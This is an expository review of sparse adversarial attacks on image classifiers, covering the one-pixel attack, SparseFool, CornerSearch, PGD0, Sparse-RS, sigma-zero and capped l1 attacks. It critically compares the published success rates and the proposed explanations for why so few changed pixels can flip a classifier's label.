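Su and colleagues attacked three types of convolutional network: an all-convolutional network (AllConv), Network in Network and VGG16. They used CIFAR-10 pictures from the official test set and from a 300,000-picture test set on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition website. The Kaggle set includes duplicated, rotated, clipped and blurred pictures, and some with random bad pixels.

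| Result | AllConv | Network in Network | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle: accuracy without attack | 86.9% | 87.7% | 85.5% |
| Kaggle: targeted success | 19.8% | 23.2% | 17.1% |
| Kaggle: untargeted success | 68.7% | 72.9% | 63.5% |
| Original: targeted success | 3.6% | 4.9% | 6.0% |
| Original: untargeted success | 22.6% | 35.2% | 31.4% |

The Kaggle results are the best known, and the abstract gives their average as 68.36%. Another version of the paper, *One Pixel Attack for Fooling* (2017), gives 67.97%, and the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) quotes 70.97%.

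On the original test pictures, the attack succeeded between a third and a half as often. These figures better show how vulnerable the networks were, since they come from unaltered pictures that the networks had classified correctly. The paper concludes in one caption that one pixel is enough for "most of the natural images", although the success rates given there are 35.2% and 31.4%.

#### Why do the two sets differ so much?

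The Kaggle experiment included pictures that the network had already misclassified. Su and colleagues treated the network's prediction for these pictures as the true label, so the attack still had to change it. Such pictures probably lie closer to a boundary than most, but there are too few of them to explain the gap. AllConv misclassified about 13% of the pictures. Even if the attack succeeded on all of those, its success rate on the rest would be (68.7 − 13.1) / 86.9, or 64%, still far above 22.6%.

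The Kaggle figures combine nine targeted attacks, but this doesn't matter much either. On the original pictures, Su and colleagues measured untargeted success rates of 22.7%, 32.0% and 30.3% by combining targeted attacks, compared with 22.6%, 35.2% and 31.4% by searching directly for untargeted ones. The targeted searches in this experiment were shorter, with 300 candidates and 50 generations, but Su and colleagues had noticed that successful attacks on the Kaggle pictures came early.

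The remaining possible causes are the pictures and the networks. Blur, clipping and bad pixels make a photograph harder to recognise, so a network's probabilities are more even and the logit gap is smaller before the attack. Su and colleagues point to the networks' higher accuracy and confidence on the original pictures. They had also altered two of the networks between the experiments, removing a pooling layer from Network in Network and a normalisation layer from AllConv. They did not test these causes separately.

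The ranking of the networks also changed. VGG16 was the hardest to fool on the Kaggle pictures but easier to fool than AllConv on the original ones.

#### Which classes does the attack reach?

A targeted attack is much harder than an untargeted one, and some targets are far easier than others. Changing one pixel often changed the prediction from cat to dog but hardly ever from cat to automobile. For most pairs of classes, the attack worked about equally often in both directions. Ships were an exception on the original pictures, since the attack often changed the prediction from ship to airplane but rarely from airplane to ship. One photograph of a dog could be misclassified as any of the nine other classes, each through a different one-pixel change and with nearly 100% confidence.

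#### ImageNet

The untargeted attack succeeded against AlexNet, an ImageNet network from 2012, on 16.04% of 150 pictures, or about 24. With so few pictures, the true rate could plausibly be from 10% to 22%. Each picture had 227 × 227 pixels, about 50 times as many as a CIFAR-10 picture, but the limit on evaluations was the same, so a longer search might have succeeded more often.

The wrong predictions had an average probability of only 22.91%, because the search lowered the true class's probability without targeting any particular other class. Su and colleagues exaggerate when they write that the attack left AlexNet's probabilities nearly uniform, since a uniform distribution over 1,000 classes would give each class 0.1%.

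In all these experiments, the pixel's colour values changed by an average of between 123 and 158 on a scale from 0 to 255, so the perturbations were large in ℓ2 norm.

### Does the search need evolution?

Su and colleagues compared differential evolution with random guessing on the Kaggle pictures. For each guess, they picked a random pixel and gave it a random colour.

| Untargeted success, Kaggle pictures | AllConv | Network in Network | VGG16 |
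|---|---|---|---|
| Differential evolution | 68.7% | 72.9% | 63.5% |
| Random search | 49.7% | 41.7% | 15.6% |

Random guessing was surprisingly effective on two of the networks, but how surprising this is depends on the number of guesses, for which the paper gives two figures. It describes 100 attempts per picture, but also states that both methods used 80,000 evaluations. With 100 guesses, a search has an even chance of success if one change in 145 fools the network, so successful changes would be common on about half the pictures. With 80,000 guesses, one in 115,000 is enough, so the result would mean only that successful changes are not extremely rare on those pictures.

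The two readings also lead to different conclusions about differential evolution. If random search made 100 guesses, differential evolution outperformed it using hundreds of times as many. If both made 80,000, the comparison is fair, and evolution made a real difference, especially on VGG16.

*Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) provides further evidence that evolutionary search isn't essential. It reports that sampling combinations of individually promising one-pixel changes outperformed evolutionary algorithms when several pixels could change.

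### Three and five pixels

Success rates on the Kaggle pictures rose quickly when the attack changed more pixels. Changing three pixels gave 86.5% untargeted and 40.6% targeted success, and changing five gave 86.3% and 44.0%.

It is unclear whether allowing five pixels instead of three helped. The table's caption lists the three-pixel result under AllConv and the five-pixel result under Network in Network, which would make the figures not comparable, but the text describes both as attacks on AllConv. If the text is right, the untargeted rate stayed flat even though a five-pixel attack can make any change that a three-pixel attack can. The reason would then probably be the search, which had to choose 25 numbers instead of 15 with the same number of evaluations.

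#### A five-pixel attack with a penalty

Nothing in the one-pixel attack discourages a glaring change. In their 2018 paper, Su and colleagues allowed five pixels to change but penalised the size of the change. The search minimises

0.25 × (probability of the true class) + 0.75 × C,

where C is the average change per altered pixel, added over red, green and blue and divided by 256.

These weights informally limit the size of the change. A candidate that changes nothing scores about 0.25 if the network is confident. A candidate that reduces the true class's probability to zero scores lower only if C is below one third, so the three colour changes must add up to less than about 85 levels, an average of about 28 per colour. Pictures that need a larger change are hard for this attack, because selection favours candidates that change nothing.

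On CIFAR-10, the five-pixel attack succeeded on 71.9% of pictures for AllConv, 77.6% for Network in Network and 56.5% for VGG16. The average change per colour value was 15 to 23 levels, compared with 123 to 145 for the one-pixel attack. However, the total change over all five pixels was only 17% to 45% smaller. The attack mostly divides the change among more pixels, so each one is less conspicuous.

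The 2018 paper also tested the settings of differential evolution, including the factor that multiplies the difference between two candidates. Raising this factor from 0.1 to 0.9 on AllConv increased the success rate only from 70.6% to 72.0%, but the average change grew from 20.3 to 25.7 levels. Su and colleagues suggest that good candidates lie in clusters, so short steps find similar candidates with smaller changes, while long steps jump to other clusters.

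They also tried crossover, in which a child inherits its parent's pixel positions, colours or both, but it didn't help. They think a pixel's position and colour only work together, so a colour that succeeds at one position is of little use at another.

Every variant used all 40,000 of its evaluations on average, probably because the rule for stopping early required a score below 0.007. To reach that score, the three colour changes would have to add up to less than 2.4 levels, even if the true class had zero probability.

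On AlexNet, the five-pixel attack succeeded on 31.9% of 250 pictures with an average change of 2.4 levels per colour. So small a change to five of 51,529 pixels can only work on pictures that are very close to the boundary. The paper doesn't mention excluding pictures that AlexNet misclassified, which could account for some of the successes.

### Why is one pixel enough?

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the effect of adversarial perturbations to many tiny changes adding up. Su and colleagues argue that their results make this explanation unnecessary, since changing a single pixel can be enough to change the predicted class.

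In a linear classifier, shifting all 3,072 entries of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 changes the score by 96 times the average size of a weight. One pixel has three entries, and shifting each by half the range changes the score by 1.5 times the average size of that pixel's weights. To change the score as much as the first attack does, the pixel would need weights about 64 times the average. So changing one pixel can change a linear classifier's prediction only if the logit gap is already small or the classifier depends heavily on that pixel. The success rates on the original test pictures suggest that some pictures meet one of these conditions and most do not. Small changes adding up across many entries can still explain the attacks that work on nearly every picture.

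#### How the change spreads through the network

Vargas and Su (2019), in *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, followed the change through a ResNet. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called kernels, over its input. Each kernel produces a feature map, which records how strongly the input matches the kernel at every position. Vargas and Su ran the network on the original picture and on the altered one, and subtracted the feature maps. For layer i and position (a, b), their propagation map is

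PM_i(a, b) = maximum over all kernels k of [F_{i,k}(a, b) − F′_{i,k}(a, b)],

where F comes from the original picture and F′ from the altered one. A second version takes the average over the kernels instead of the maximum.

In a successful attack, the difference between the original and attacked images' feature maps starts as a small spot and widens from layer to layer. By the last layer, it strongly affects more than a quarter of the map, and at some positions it is almost as large as the largest value in the original feature map. All the successful attacks that Vargas and Su examined looked similar.

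They found the spread surprising, although the architecture makes some of it inevitable. With 3 × 3 kernels, one pixel can affect 3 × 3 positions after the first layer, 5 × 5 after the second and 31 × 31 after the fifteenth, which is almost a whole CIFAR-10 image. Their finding that the difference stays strong as it spreads is more informative, because it could have faded.

Yet many failed attacks look like successful ones. Vargas and Su moved the altered pixel to places where the attack no longer worked. In one example, the difference had almost vanished by the last layer. In another, it spread as strongly as in a successful attack, and the network's confidence fell from 99% to 52%, not quite enough to change the label. In a third, it also spread strongly, but the confidence fell only from 100% to 99%.

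Vargas and Su averaged the difference in each layer over 1,000 attacks, 318 successful and 682 failed, and the averages were nearly the same for both groups. The only distinction they found was that the failed attacks tended to be farther from the centre of the picture and to spread more evenly.

A strong difference in the last layer may therefore be necessary for a one-pixel attack, but it isn't sufficient. A simple explanation is that the direction of the difference matters as well as its size. The logits of a ResNet are weighted sums of its last features. If those features change by Δh, the gap between the logits of the current class y and a rival class k changes by (w_y − w_k)·Δh, where w_y and w_k are the two classes' weights. Even a large Δh doesn't change the gap if it is perpendicular to w_y − w_k. Propagation maps measure only the size of Δh, not its direction.

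#### What happens at neighbouring pixels?

Vargas and Su also tested how much the position of the changed pixel matters. They attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, counting successes only on pictures the network had originally classified correctly, and had 2,934 successes on LeNet and 1,638 on ResNet. For each success, they applied the same change to a random pixel and, separately, to one of the eight pixels next to the original position.

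| Test | LeNet | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original one-pixel attack | 59% | 33% |
| Same change at a random pixel | 4.9% | 3.1% |
| Same change at a neighbouring pixel | 33.1% | 31.3% |

Successful attacks still worked about a third of the time when the change was moved to a neighbouring pixel, seven to ten times as often as when it was moved to a random one. So the weakness covers a small area of the picture rather than a single pixel. Vargas and Su go further and call neighbouring pixels "equally vulnerable", although about two-thirds of the attacks failed when the change was moved by one pixel.

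One proposed explanation for why the attack can still work when moved to a neighbouring pixel is that the two pixels share receptive fields. A neuron's receptive field is the part of the picture that can influence it, and neighbouring pixels lie in many of the same fields. This explanation assumes that moving the pixel leaves the neuron's output unchanged. But a kernel gives each position in its field a different weight, so the output does change, and the move mostly shifts the response in the feature map by one position. Later layers often ignore such small shifts, which could also explain why neighbouring pixels work. The experiment with neighbouring pixels didn't vary the size of the receptive fields, so it can't separate the two explanations.

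Vargas and Su propose that a successful pixel draws the network's attention away from the parts of the picture that matter for the correct class. They call this the conflicting saliency hypothesis and leave it untested. Existing experiments show where one-pixel attacks work and how their effect spreads through the network, but they don't let us predict which pixel of a new picture will change the label.

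### Does the attack work on other networks?

The closest replications come from overlapping teams. The 33% that Vargas and Su found for ResNet is in line with the original test-set results. Kotyan and Vargas (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Assessment*, attacked a ResNet and a CapsNet, an architecture that represents features by groups of neurons. They compared differential evolution with CMA-ES, an optimiser that draws candidates from a normal distribution and reshapes it around the best ones. These are the success rates on 100 CIFAR-10 pictures:

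| Network and optimiser | 1 pixel | 3 pixels | 5 pixels | 10 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, differential evolution | 24% | 70% | 75% | 79% |
| ResNet, CMA-ES | 12% | 52% | 73% | 85% |
| CapsNet, differential evolution | 21% | 37% | 49% | 57% |
| CapsNet, CMA-ES | 20% | 39% | 40% | 41% |

Each figure comes from only 100 pictures, so it could easily be off by eight points or more. But the jump from one pixel to three on the ResNet is too large to be due to chance, so one pixel is close to the limit of what works on this network. Su and colleagues had suggested that CMA-ES might improve the attack. With one pixel, CMA-ES succeeded half as often as the original attack on the ResNet and did no better on the CapsNet.

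*Pixle* (2022), which introduces a rival attack, reports that the attack of Su and colleagues, using five pixels, fooled a ResNet-18 on 64.7% of CIFAR-10 pictures and a VGG-11 on 84.5%. Targeted attacks failed for most pairs of classes.

More recent work has mostly changed the search method. *One Pixel Adversarial Attacks via Sketched Programs* (2023) reports attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks that often need about a tenth as many queries as earlier ones. Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2025), in *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*, compared gradient-free optimisers for black-box attacks in general. Consensus-based optimisation, which pulls all candidates towards a weighted average of the population and adds random noise, outperformed comparable methods in untargeted attacks on ImageNet but did worst in targeted ones.

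#### Vision transformers

There is very little evidence on how the one-pixel attack affects vision transformers, which cut a picture into square patches and process them together. Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, selected 32 studies from the literature up to February 2026. Almost all the experiments were on convolutional networks, many of them on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and virtually none measured the attack on vision transformers in a standardised way. Morshed and colleagues warn against reading this gap as a sign that newer networks are safer or weaker. They also consider the published success rates too inconsistent to compare across studies, since the pictures, networks and search budgets differ.

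The closest evidence comes from attacks that alter more than one pixel. *Patch-Fool* (2022) compared transformers with convolutional networks while varying the share of altered pixels and the number of patches that contained them. Convolutional networks were less robust than transformers when the attack altered very few pixels or scattered them over many patches, but more robust when the altered pixels were concentrated in one patch. This suggests that a single pixel would fool a transformer less often than a convolutional network. But one of the shares tested, 0.5%, is about 250 pixels in a 224 × 224 picture, so applying the result to one pixel is a guess.

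*One Pixel is All I Need* (2024) reports that changing one pixel can make vision transformers fail on any input, but this does not replicate the result of Su and colleagues. The paper follows research on hidden backdoors and studies triggers, which are patterns meant to work on every picture. Su and colleagues search for a new pixel and colour for each picture and do not change the network.

#### Adversarially trained networks

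There is almost as little evidence on hardened networks. Kotyan and Vargas included an adversarially trained ResNet among three defences they tested, and concluded that current networks and defences were vulnerable at every level from one pixel to ten. However, they counted a network as vulnerable at a given level if the attack fooled it on even one picture. Adversarial training usually limits the largest change to any entry, often to 8/255 on CIFAR-10. A one-pixel attack changes its pixel by about half the full range, far more than such training covers, so a network trained to resist small changes across the whole picture may still be fooled by one large change.

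## How do other sparse attacks choose which pixels to change?

The one-pixel attack uses differential evolution to choose its pixel, and it fails on most ordinary photographs because changing one pixel is not enough. An attack that can change several pixels has to choose a set of them, and the number of possible sets grows very quickly with the number of pixels changed. A CIFAR-10 picture has about 9 trillion sets of five pixels and 3 × 10²³ sets of ten, without counting the choice of colours. Sparse attacks differ mainly in how they avoid searching all these sets.

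### Why plain gradient descent fails

Gradient descent cannot minimize ℓ0 directly. ℓ0 counts the entries that a perturbation changes, so reducing one entry's change from 0.3 to 0.2 leaves the count the same, and only reducing it to exactly zero lowers the count. The gradient of ℓ0 is therefore zero wherever it exists, so it cannot be used to choose which entries to restore.

If the boundary is flat, it is easy to find the fewest entries to change, even without a gradient of ℓ0. The most each entry can lower the logit gap is the rate at which the gap falls as the entry changes, times the room the entry has before it reaches a pixel limit. An attack can sort the entries by this product and change them from the largest down until the gap closes. Suppose the gap is 2, the rates for three entries are 4, 3 and 1, and each entry can change by at most 0.4. The entries can then lower the gap by at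 most 1.6, 1.2 and 0.4. No single entry can close the gap, but the first two together can, so the ℓ0 distance is 2.

In a neural network, changing one pixel alters the effect of changing the others. Two pixels that have little effect on their own may change the label together, and the most effective single pixel may not belong to the smallest set that does so. An exact search would have to try combinations of pixels, so practical attacks use heuristics.

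### Saliency ranking

The simplest shortcut is to make one small choice at a time, treating the boundary as flat for each. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues introduced in 2015, does this for a chosen target class. It computes how each entry affects every class's score, then ranks pairs of entries by how much changing them would raise the target's score and lower the total of the others. JSMA changes the best pair, recomputes the gradients and repeats.

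Ranking pairs takes a lot of computation for large pictures. An MNIST picture has about 307,000 pairs of entries, a CIFAR-10 picture 4.7 million and a typical ImageNet picture 11 billion. Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018), in *SparseFool*, left JSMA out of their ImageNet experiments for this reason. JSMA is also greedy, so a poor early choice can make it change more pixels than necessary.

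### SparseFool: DeepFool's normal with an ℓ1 step

Another shortcut is to minimise ℓ1 instead of ℓ0. ℓ1 changes gradually with each entry, yet its minimum usually has few non-zero entries. In the example above, each unit of ℓ1 length closes 4 units of the gap when used on the first entry, 3 on the second and 1 on the third. The smallest ℓ1 perturbation therefore changes the first entry up to its limit before changing the second. Minimising ℓ2 spreads the change across entries, because each further increase to the same entry adds more to the squared ℓ2 length than the last.

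| Solution | Changes | Entries changed | ℓ1 | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest ℓ1 | (0.4, 0.133, 0) | 2 | 0.533 | 0.422 |
| Smallest ℓ2 | (0.308, 0.231, 0.077) | 3 | 0.615 | 0.392 |

The smallest ℓ1 perturbation is not always the sparsest. Suppose the gap is still 2, but there are only two entries, with rates 4 and 3 and room for changes of 0.1 and 0.9. The ℓ1 solution changes the first entry by the full 0.1 and the second by 0.533, for a total of 0.633. Changing the second entry alone, by 0.667, also closes the gap. This perturbation has a slightly larger ℓ1 norm but is sparser.

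DeepFool has an ℓ1 version, but it does not keep pixel values within the valid range, and clipping them to that range often undoes the label change. Modas and colleagues found that ℓ1-DeepFool fooled a VGG-16 network on almost every ImageNet picture while changing an average of 0.037% of the pixels. After clipping, it fooled the network on only 13% of the pictures. Clipping during the attack's iterations did not help.

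SparseFool uses DeepFool to find the boundary and then solves the ℓ1 problem with the limits included:

1. Run ordinary ℓ2 DeepFool from the current point x to reach a boundary point x_B.
2. Compute the normal w at x_B, the gradient of the new class's logit minus the gradient of the original class's logit.
3. Take the entry d with the largest |w_d| and change it by |w·(x − x_B)| / |w_d| in the direction of w_d's sign, which would reach the plane through x_B. Clip the entry to its valid range.
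4. If the point has not reached the plane, exclude that entry and repeat step 3 with the next largest weight.
5. If the label has not changed, return to step 1 from the new point.

In the example, DeepFool supplies the normal (4, 3, 1). The first entry would need to change by 2/4 = 0.5, but its change stops at 0.4, which leaves a gap of 2 − 4 × 0.4 = 0.4. The second entry closes this gap with a change of 0.4/3 = 0.133.

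A sparse step can end far from x_B, where the boundary has curved away from the plane. Modas and colleagues therefore move the plane farther out, so that it passes through x + λ(x_B − x) with λ ≥ 1. A larger λ makes the attack faster and more reliable but the perturbation less sparse. They used λ = 1 on MNIST and λ = 3 on CIFAR-10.

#### Results

The next table gives the median number of changed pixels, the success rate and the average time per picture. Modas and colleagues extended the one-pixel attack by allowing one more pixel at a time until it succeeded. They ran this extended version on only 100 pictures.

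| Network | SparseFool | JSMA | One-pixel attack, extended |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 13 pixels, 99.9%, 0.14 s | 38 pixels, 95.7%, 0.66 s | 74 pixels, 100%, 310 s |
| VGG-19 (CIFAR-10) | 11 pixels, 100%, 0.34 s | 23 pixels, 98.1%, 6.3 s | 1.5 pixels, 100%, 103 s |
| ResNet-18 (CIFAR-10) | 13 pixels, 100%, 0.69 s | 40 pixels, 100%, 8.7 s | 2 pixels, 100%, 167 s |

The comparison is a little unfair to JSMA, which targeted a random class even though any change of label counted as a success. On CIFAR-10, SparseFool was over 200 times faster than the evolutionary search but changed about seven times as many pixels, so it was far from the minimum. The evolutionary search is not a reliable guide to the minimum either, since it needed far more pixels than SparseFool on MNIST.

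SparseFool was fast enough for ImageNet. It fooled four networks on all 4,000 test pictures, taking 5 to 10 seconds per picture and changing a median of 0.14% to 0.29% of the pixels. For VGG-16, that is about 90 pixels of a 224 × 224 picture. Setting a similar number of randomly chosen entries to their minimum or maximum changed the label on only 10% to 18% of pictures, so the choice of entries matters.

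### CornerSearch: testing every pixel

*Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* introduces CornerSearch, a black-box attack that measures the effect of each pixel directly:

1. For each pixel, try the eight colours in which red, green and blue are each either 0 or 1. These are the corners of the colour cube. Stop if any of the changes succeeds.
2. For each rival class, rank the single-pixel changes by how much they help that class against the current one. Make one further ranking for a change to any class.
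3. Draw k changes at random from the top N of a ranking and apply them together. Position i in the ranking has probability (2N − 2i + 1)/N².
4. Try many such combinations from each ranking, starting with k = 2 and increasing k until the label changes.

With N = 100, each draw has a 2% chance of picking the top-ranked change and a 0.01% chance of picking the last. The search favours pixels that work well on their own but tries different combinations, so one poor choice cannot make the whole search fail. However, it will rarely find a set of pixels that work only together.

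The first step takes 8,192 queries for a CIFAR-10 picture. The experiments used up to 1,000 combinations per ranking and up to 50 pixels, so a failed attack on CIFAR-10 needs nearly 500,000 queries. The next table compares the attacks on 1,000 test pictures per dataset, using a Network in Network model for each.

| Attack | MNIST: median pixels | MNIST: success | CIFAR-10: median pixels | CIFAR-10: success |
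|---|---|---|---|---|
| CornerSearch | 7 | 97.4% | 2 | 99.6% |
| Pointwise attack | 8 | 92.4% | 3 | 100% |
| SparseFool | 12 | 100% | 12 | 100% |
| Carlini and Wagner's ℓ0 attack | 44 | 87.9% | 11 | 100% |
| JSMA | 46 | 99.6% | 47 | 100% |

The pointwise attack and Carlini and Wagner's ℓ0 attack work in the opposite direction to CornerSearch. They start with a successful perturbation of many pixels and gradually restore those that don't need to change.

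JSMA's median on CIFAR-10 is more than 20 times CornerSearch's, so measuring this network with JSMA alone would greatly overestimate its ℓ0 distances.

CornerSearch scales badly because the number of single-pixel tests grows with the size of the picture. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, CornerSearch took 953 seconds per picture, while SparseFool took 17. CornerSearch changed fewer pixels, with a median of 50 compared with 101 for SparseFool, but it succeeded on only 93% of the 89 pictures, while SparseFool succeeded on all 89.

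#### ℓ0-projected gradient descent

The same paper adapts PGD to ℓ0. The attack, PGD₀, takes a gradient step that may change every pixel and then restores all but k of them:

x ← P_k(x + η × g/‖g‖₁),

where g is the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, η is the step size and P_k finds the nearest valid picture that differs from the original in at most k pixels.

The projection P_k can be computed simply and exactly. It clips each pixel to the valid range, calculates how much keeping that pixel's change would reduce the squared distance to the proposed point, and keeps the k changes with the largest reductions. Suppose a step proposes changes of +0.5, −0.3 and +0.4 to three grey pixels, and k is 2. If the first pixel starts at 0.95, it can rise by only 0.05, so keeping its change reduces the squared distance by 0.5² − 0.45² = 0.0475. If the other two can change by the full amounts, keeping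 their changes reduces it by 0.09 and 0.16, so the projection keeps those two changes and restores the first pixel.

PGD₀ works with a fixed limit of k changed pixels, so it needs a separate run for each k. With 20 iterations and ten restarts, it took 0.06 seconds per MNIST picture, compared with 9.8 seconds for CornerSearch, and it was the strongest attack on the MNIST network for limits of four pixels or more. On the reduced ImageNet, with a limit of 100 pixels, it succeeded on 39% of pictures, compared with 49% for SparseFool and 64% for CornerSearch.

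PGD₀ is also fast enough to use in adversarial training. When CornerSearch could change up to ten pixels of a CIFAR-10 picture, an ordinary network's accuracy fell to 2.2%. Training on ℓ∞ perturbations raised that accuracy to 10.8%, training on ℓ2 perturbations to 13.8% and training with PGD₀ to 46.0%. So on this network, training against small changes across the whole picture gave little protection against large changes to a few pixels.

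Large changes to isolated pixels are easy to see, especially in a clear sky, so the paper also tests versions of both attacks that limit each pixel's change according to the variation around it. Pixels in uniform areas or along horizontal and vertical edges cannot change. These limited versions still fooled ordinary networks on 50% to 70% of pictures.

### Sparse-RS: random swaps

CornerSearch spends most of its first step on pixels that it never uses. Sparse-RS, the random search of Croce and colleagues, skips that step. It starts with k random pixels, gives each a random corner colour, and repeats:

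1. Restore a random share α of the k pixels and change the same number of other pixels to random corner colours.
2. Run the network once. Keep the swap if the logit gap has fallen. Otherwise, undo it.

With k = 50 and α = 0.2, each swap replaces ten pixels. The attack lowers α during the run, so it makes large swaps at first and smaller ones later. When the limit applies to entries, the attack treats each colour value as a separate grey pixel.

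Random swaps sound wasteful, but the attack does not need the best k entries, only k good ones. Croce and colleagues prove a bound for linear classifiers with d binary inputs. If the attack swaps one entry at a time, the expected number of queries until all k of its entries are among the m most useful is less than

(d − k) × k × (ln k + 2) / (m − k).

For d = 150,528, k = 50 and m = 15,000 (roughly the top tenth), this gives about 3,000 queries, compared with about 150,000 for measuring every entry separately.

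Croce and colleagues tested the attack on two ordinary ImageNet networks. The table shows the share of pictures each network misclassified after the attack, including those it already got wrong.

| Limit | Attack | Access | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 pixels | Sparse-RS | black-box | 98.2% | 95.8% |
| 50 pixels | PGD₀ | white-box | 87.0% | 81.2% |
| 50 pixels | CornerSearch | black-box | 82.0% | 72.0% |
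| 50 entries | Sparse-RS | black-box | 92.8% | 88.8% |
| 50 entries | PDPGD | white-box | 89.6% | 87.2% |
| 50 entries | FMN | white-box | 83.8% | 77.6% |
| 50 entries | SparseFool | white-box | 43.6% | 42.0% |

Sparse-RS had a limit of 10,000 queries per picture, and CornerSearch had 600,000. When allowed to change up to 150 pixels, Sparse-RS fooled VGG-16 on every picture that the network had classified correctly, using an average of 171 queries and a median of 25.

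The black-box attack beat white-box attacks even though they have strictly more information, which means the white-box attacks of the time were missing many sparse perturbations. Croce and colleagues attribute this to the discrete set of permitted changes, which is also one reason gradients are a poor guide for the one-pixel attack.

A black-box attack also helps when gradients exist but take too much computation. Two MNIST classifiers, ABS and Binary ABS, run a long optimisation for every prediction. With a limit of 12 pixels, earlier attacks raised the classifiers' error rates on 100 pictures to at most 31% and 28%, respectively, while Sparse-RS raised them to 55% and 51%.

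Like PGD₀, Sparse-RS is a fixed-budget attack, so it does not look for the smallest number of pixels.

### σ-zero: a smooth count and a threshold

σ-zero, the 2024 attack of Cinà and colleagues, returns to gradients and searches for the smallest number of changed entries. It replaces the count with a smooth approximation,

sum over all entries of δ_i² / (δ_i² + σ), with σ = 0.001.

An entry that has not changed adds 0, and one that has changed a lot adds almost 1.

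| Change to the entry | Contribution to the smooth count | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.009 | 5.9 |
| 0.03 | 0.47 | 16.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.99 | 0.07 |

The slope determines how strongly gradient descent pushes the entry back towards zero. It is large for small changes and close to zero for large ones, so the attack removes only the small ones. An ℓ1 penalty pushes every changed entry back equally hard.

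σ-zero minimises the smooth count, divided by the number of entries, plus a loss. The loss is zero once the label has changed, and otherwise equals the logit gap plus 1. The extra 1 outweighs the count, which is at most 1 after the division, so a successful perturbation always scores better than leaving the picture unchanged. The attack therefore needs no weight between the two terms, unlike C&W.

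Each iteration has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient g of this objective and update δ ← δ − η × g/‖g‖∞.
2. Clip the picture to the valid range.
3. Set every change smaller than a threshold τ to exactly zero.
4. Raise τ by 0.01 × η if the label has changed, and lower it by the same amount if not.

The third step is necessary because the smooth count alone leaves many tiny changes. When Cinà and colleagues removed this step, the attack changed every entry a little. The threshold τ starts at 0.3. The step size η starts at 1 and shrinks during the run.

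In the example with rates 4, 3 and 1, the first update proposes changes of 1, 0.75 and 0.25. Clipping reduces them to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.25, and the threshold removes the last. The other two close the gap, so σ-zero reaches the minimum of two changed entries in one iteration. The perturbation's ℓ1 length is 0.8, compared with 0.533 for SparseFool, because σ-zero is not designed to keep large changes small.

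#### Results

Cinà and colleagues gave most attacks 1,000 iterations, or about 2,000 queries per picture. The table shows the median number of changed entries, not pixels.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, hardened in ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10, hardened in ℓ1 | ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-18 | ImageNet, hardened in ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMN | 26 | 52 | 12 | 58 |
| Brendel & Bethge | 16 | 34 | 7 | 31 |
| σ-zero | 11 | 32 | 5 | 23 |

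All three attacks eventually succeeded on every picture. The Brendel & Bethge attack starts from a picture that the network already misclassifies and follows the decision boundary towards the original. Its results were close to σ-zero's, but on the ImageNet ResNet-18 it took 232 seconds per picture, compared with 1.2 seconds for σ-zero.

SparseFool did much worse here than in its own paper, where Modas and colleagues reported a median of 25 changed pixels on a CIFAR-10 network hardened against ℓ∞ attacks. For both CIFAR-10 networks in the table, it succeeded on fewer than 60% of pictures, with a median of 3,072 changed entries, which is every entry in the picture. The networks and settings differed, so the method itself may not be the cause.

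σ-zero also did well against fixed-budget attacks. The next table gives the success rates on two of the same networks, counting pictures that the network already misclassified as successes.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, hardened in ℓ∞: 24 entries | ImageNet, hardened in ℓ∞: 100 entries |
|---|---|---|
| σ-zero | 77.1% | 78.8% |
| Sparse-RS | 72.5% | 45.9% |
| Sparse-PGD, better version | 66.4% | 66.3% |
| PGD₀ | 38.2% | not run |

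σ-zero won 17 of the 18 comparisons of this kind. Sparse-RS had as many queries as the others but no access to gradients.

The size of σ-zero's lead may depend on the query budget. *Sparse-PGD* (2024) ran attacks for up to 10,000 iterations, or until they stopped improving, and combined versions of its own attack with Sparse-RS in an ensemble called Sparse-AutoAttack. Cinà and colleagues ran up to 5,000 iterations and describe σ-zero as still competitive. Scionis and colleagues have since also built attack ensembles for ℓ0, because existing benchmarks of hardened networks do not cover sparse perturbations.

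### Do ℓ1 attacks need large changes?

ℓ1 attacks tend to concentrate their changes on a few entries, but an ℓ1 budget does not force them to. A budget of 4 allows four entries to change by the full range, or 400 entries to change by 0.01. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, measured how much success these attacks lose when large changes are off limits.

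Shirian and colleagues kept the ℓ1 budget fixed and capped the change to any one entry, with caps ranging from 64/255 down to 2/255. They tested three attacks: an ℓ1 version of APGD, FMN, and SLIDE, which updates only the entries with the largest gradients. At every step, the capped attacks projected onto the set that satisfies the budget, the cap and the valid pixel range together. For each attack and network, they looked for the tightest cap that preserved at least 95% of the uncapped attack's success rate.

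On six ordinary CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet networks, all 18 combinations met this standard with a cap of 32/255 or less. At the chosen caps, the median combination kept 97% of its success, while its largest change fell by 80% and its effective number of changed entries almost tripled. The effective number is ‖δ‖₁²/‖δ‖₂², which equals n when n entries change by the same amount.

For example, APGD succeeded on 89.0% of pictures against an ImageNet ResNet-50 without a cap and on 85.0% with a cap of 4/255. When Shirian and colleagues gave the uncapped attack the same ℓ1 length as the capped attack on the same pictures, its median largest change was 0.457, compared with 0.016 for the capped attack, so the capped attack's smaller changes were not simply the result of using less of the budget.

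In *SparseFool*, Modas and colleagues had similarly found that their attack on an ImageNet ResNet-101 changed almost the same number of pixels whenever the limit on the change to each entry was above about 25/255.

The attack has to respect the cap during the search. On a CIFAR-10 network, clipping finished FMN perturbations to 16/255 left a success rate of 3.8%, while searching under the same cap gave 91.9%. Clipping exposed the same weakness in ℓ1-DeepFool.

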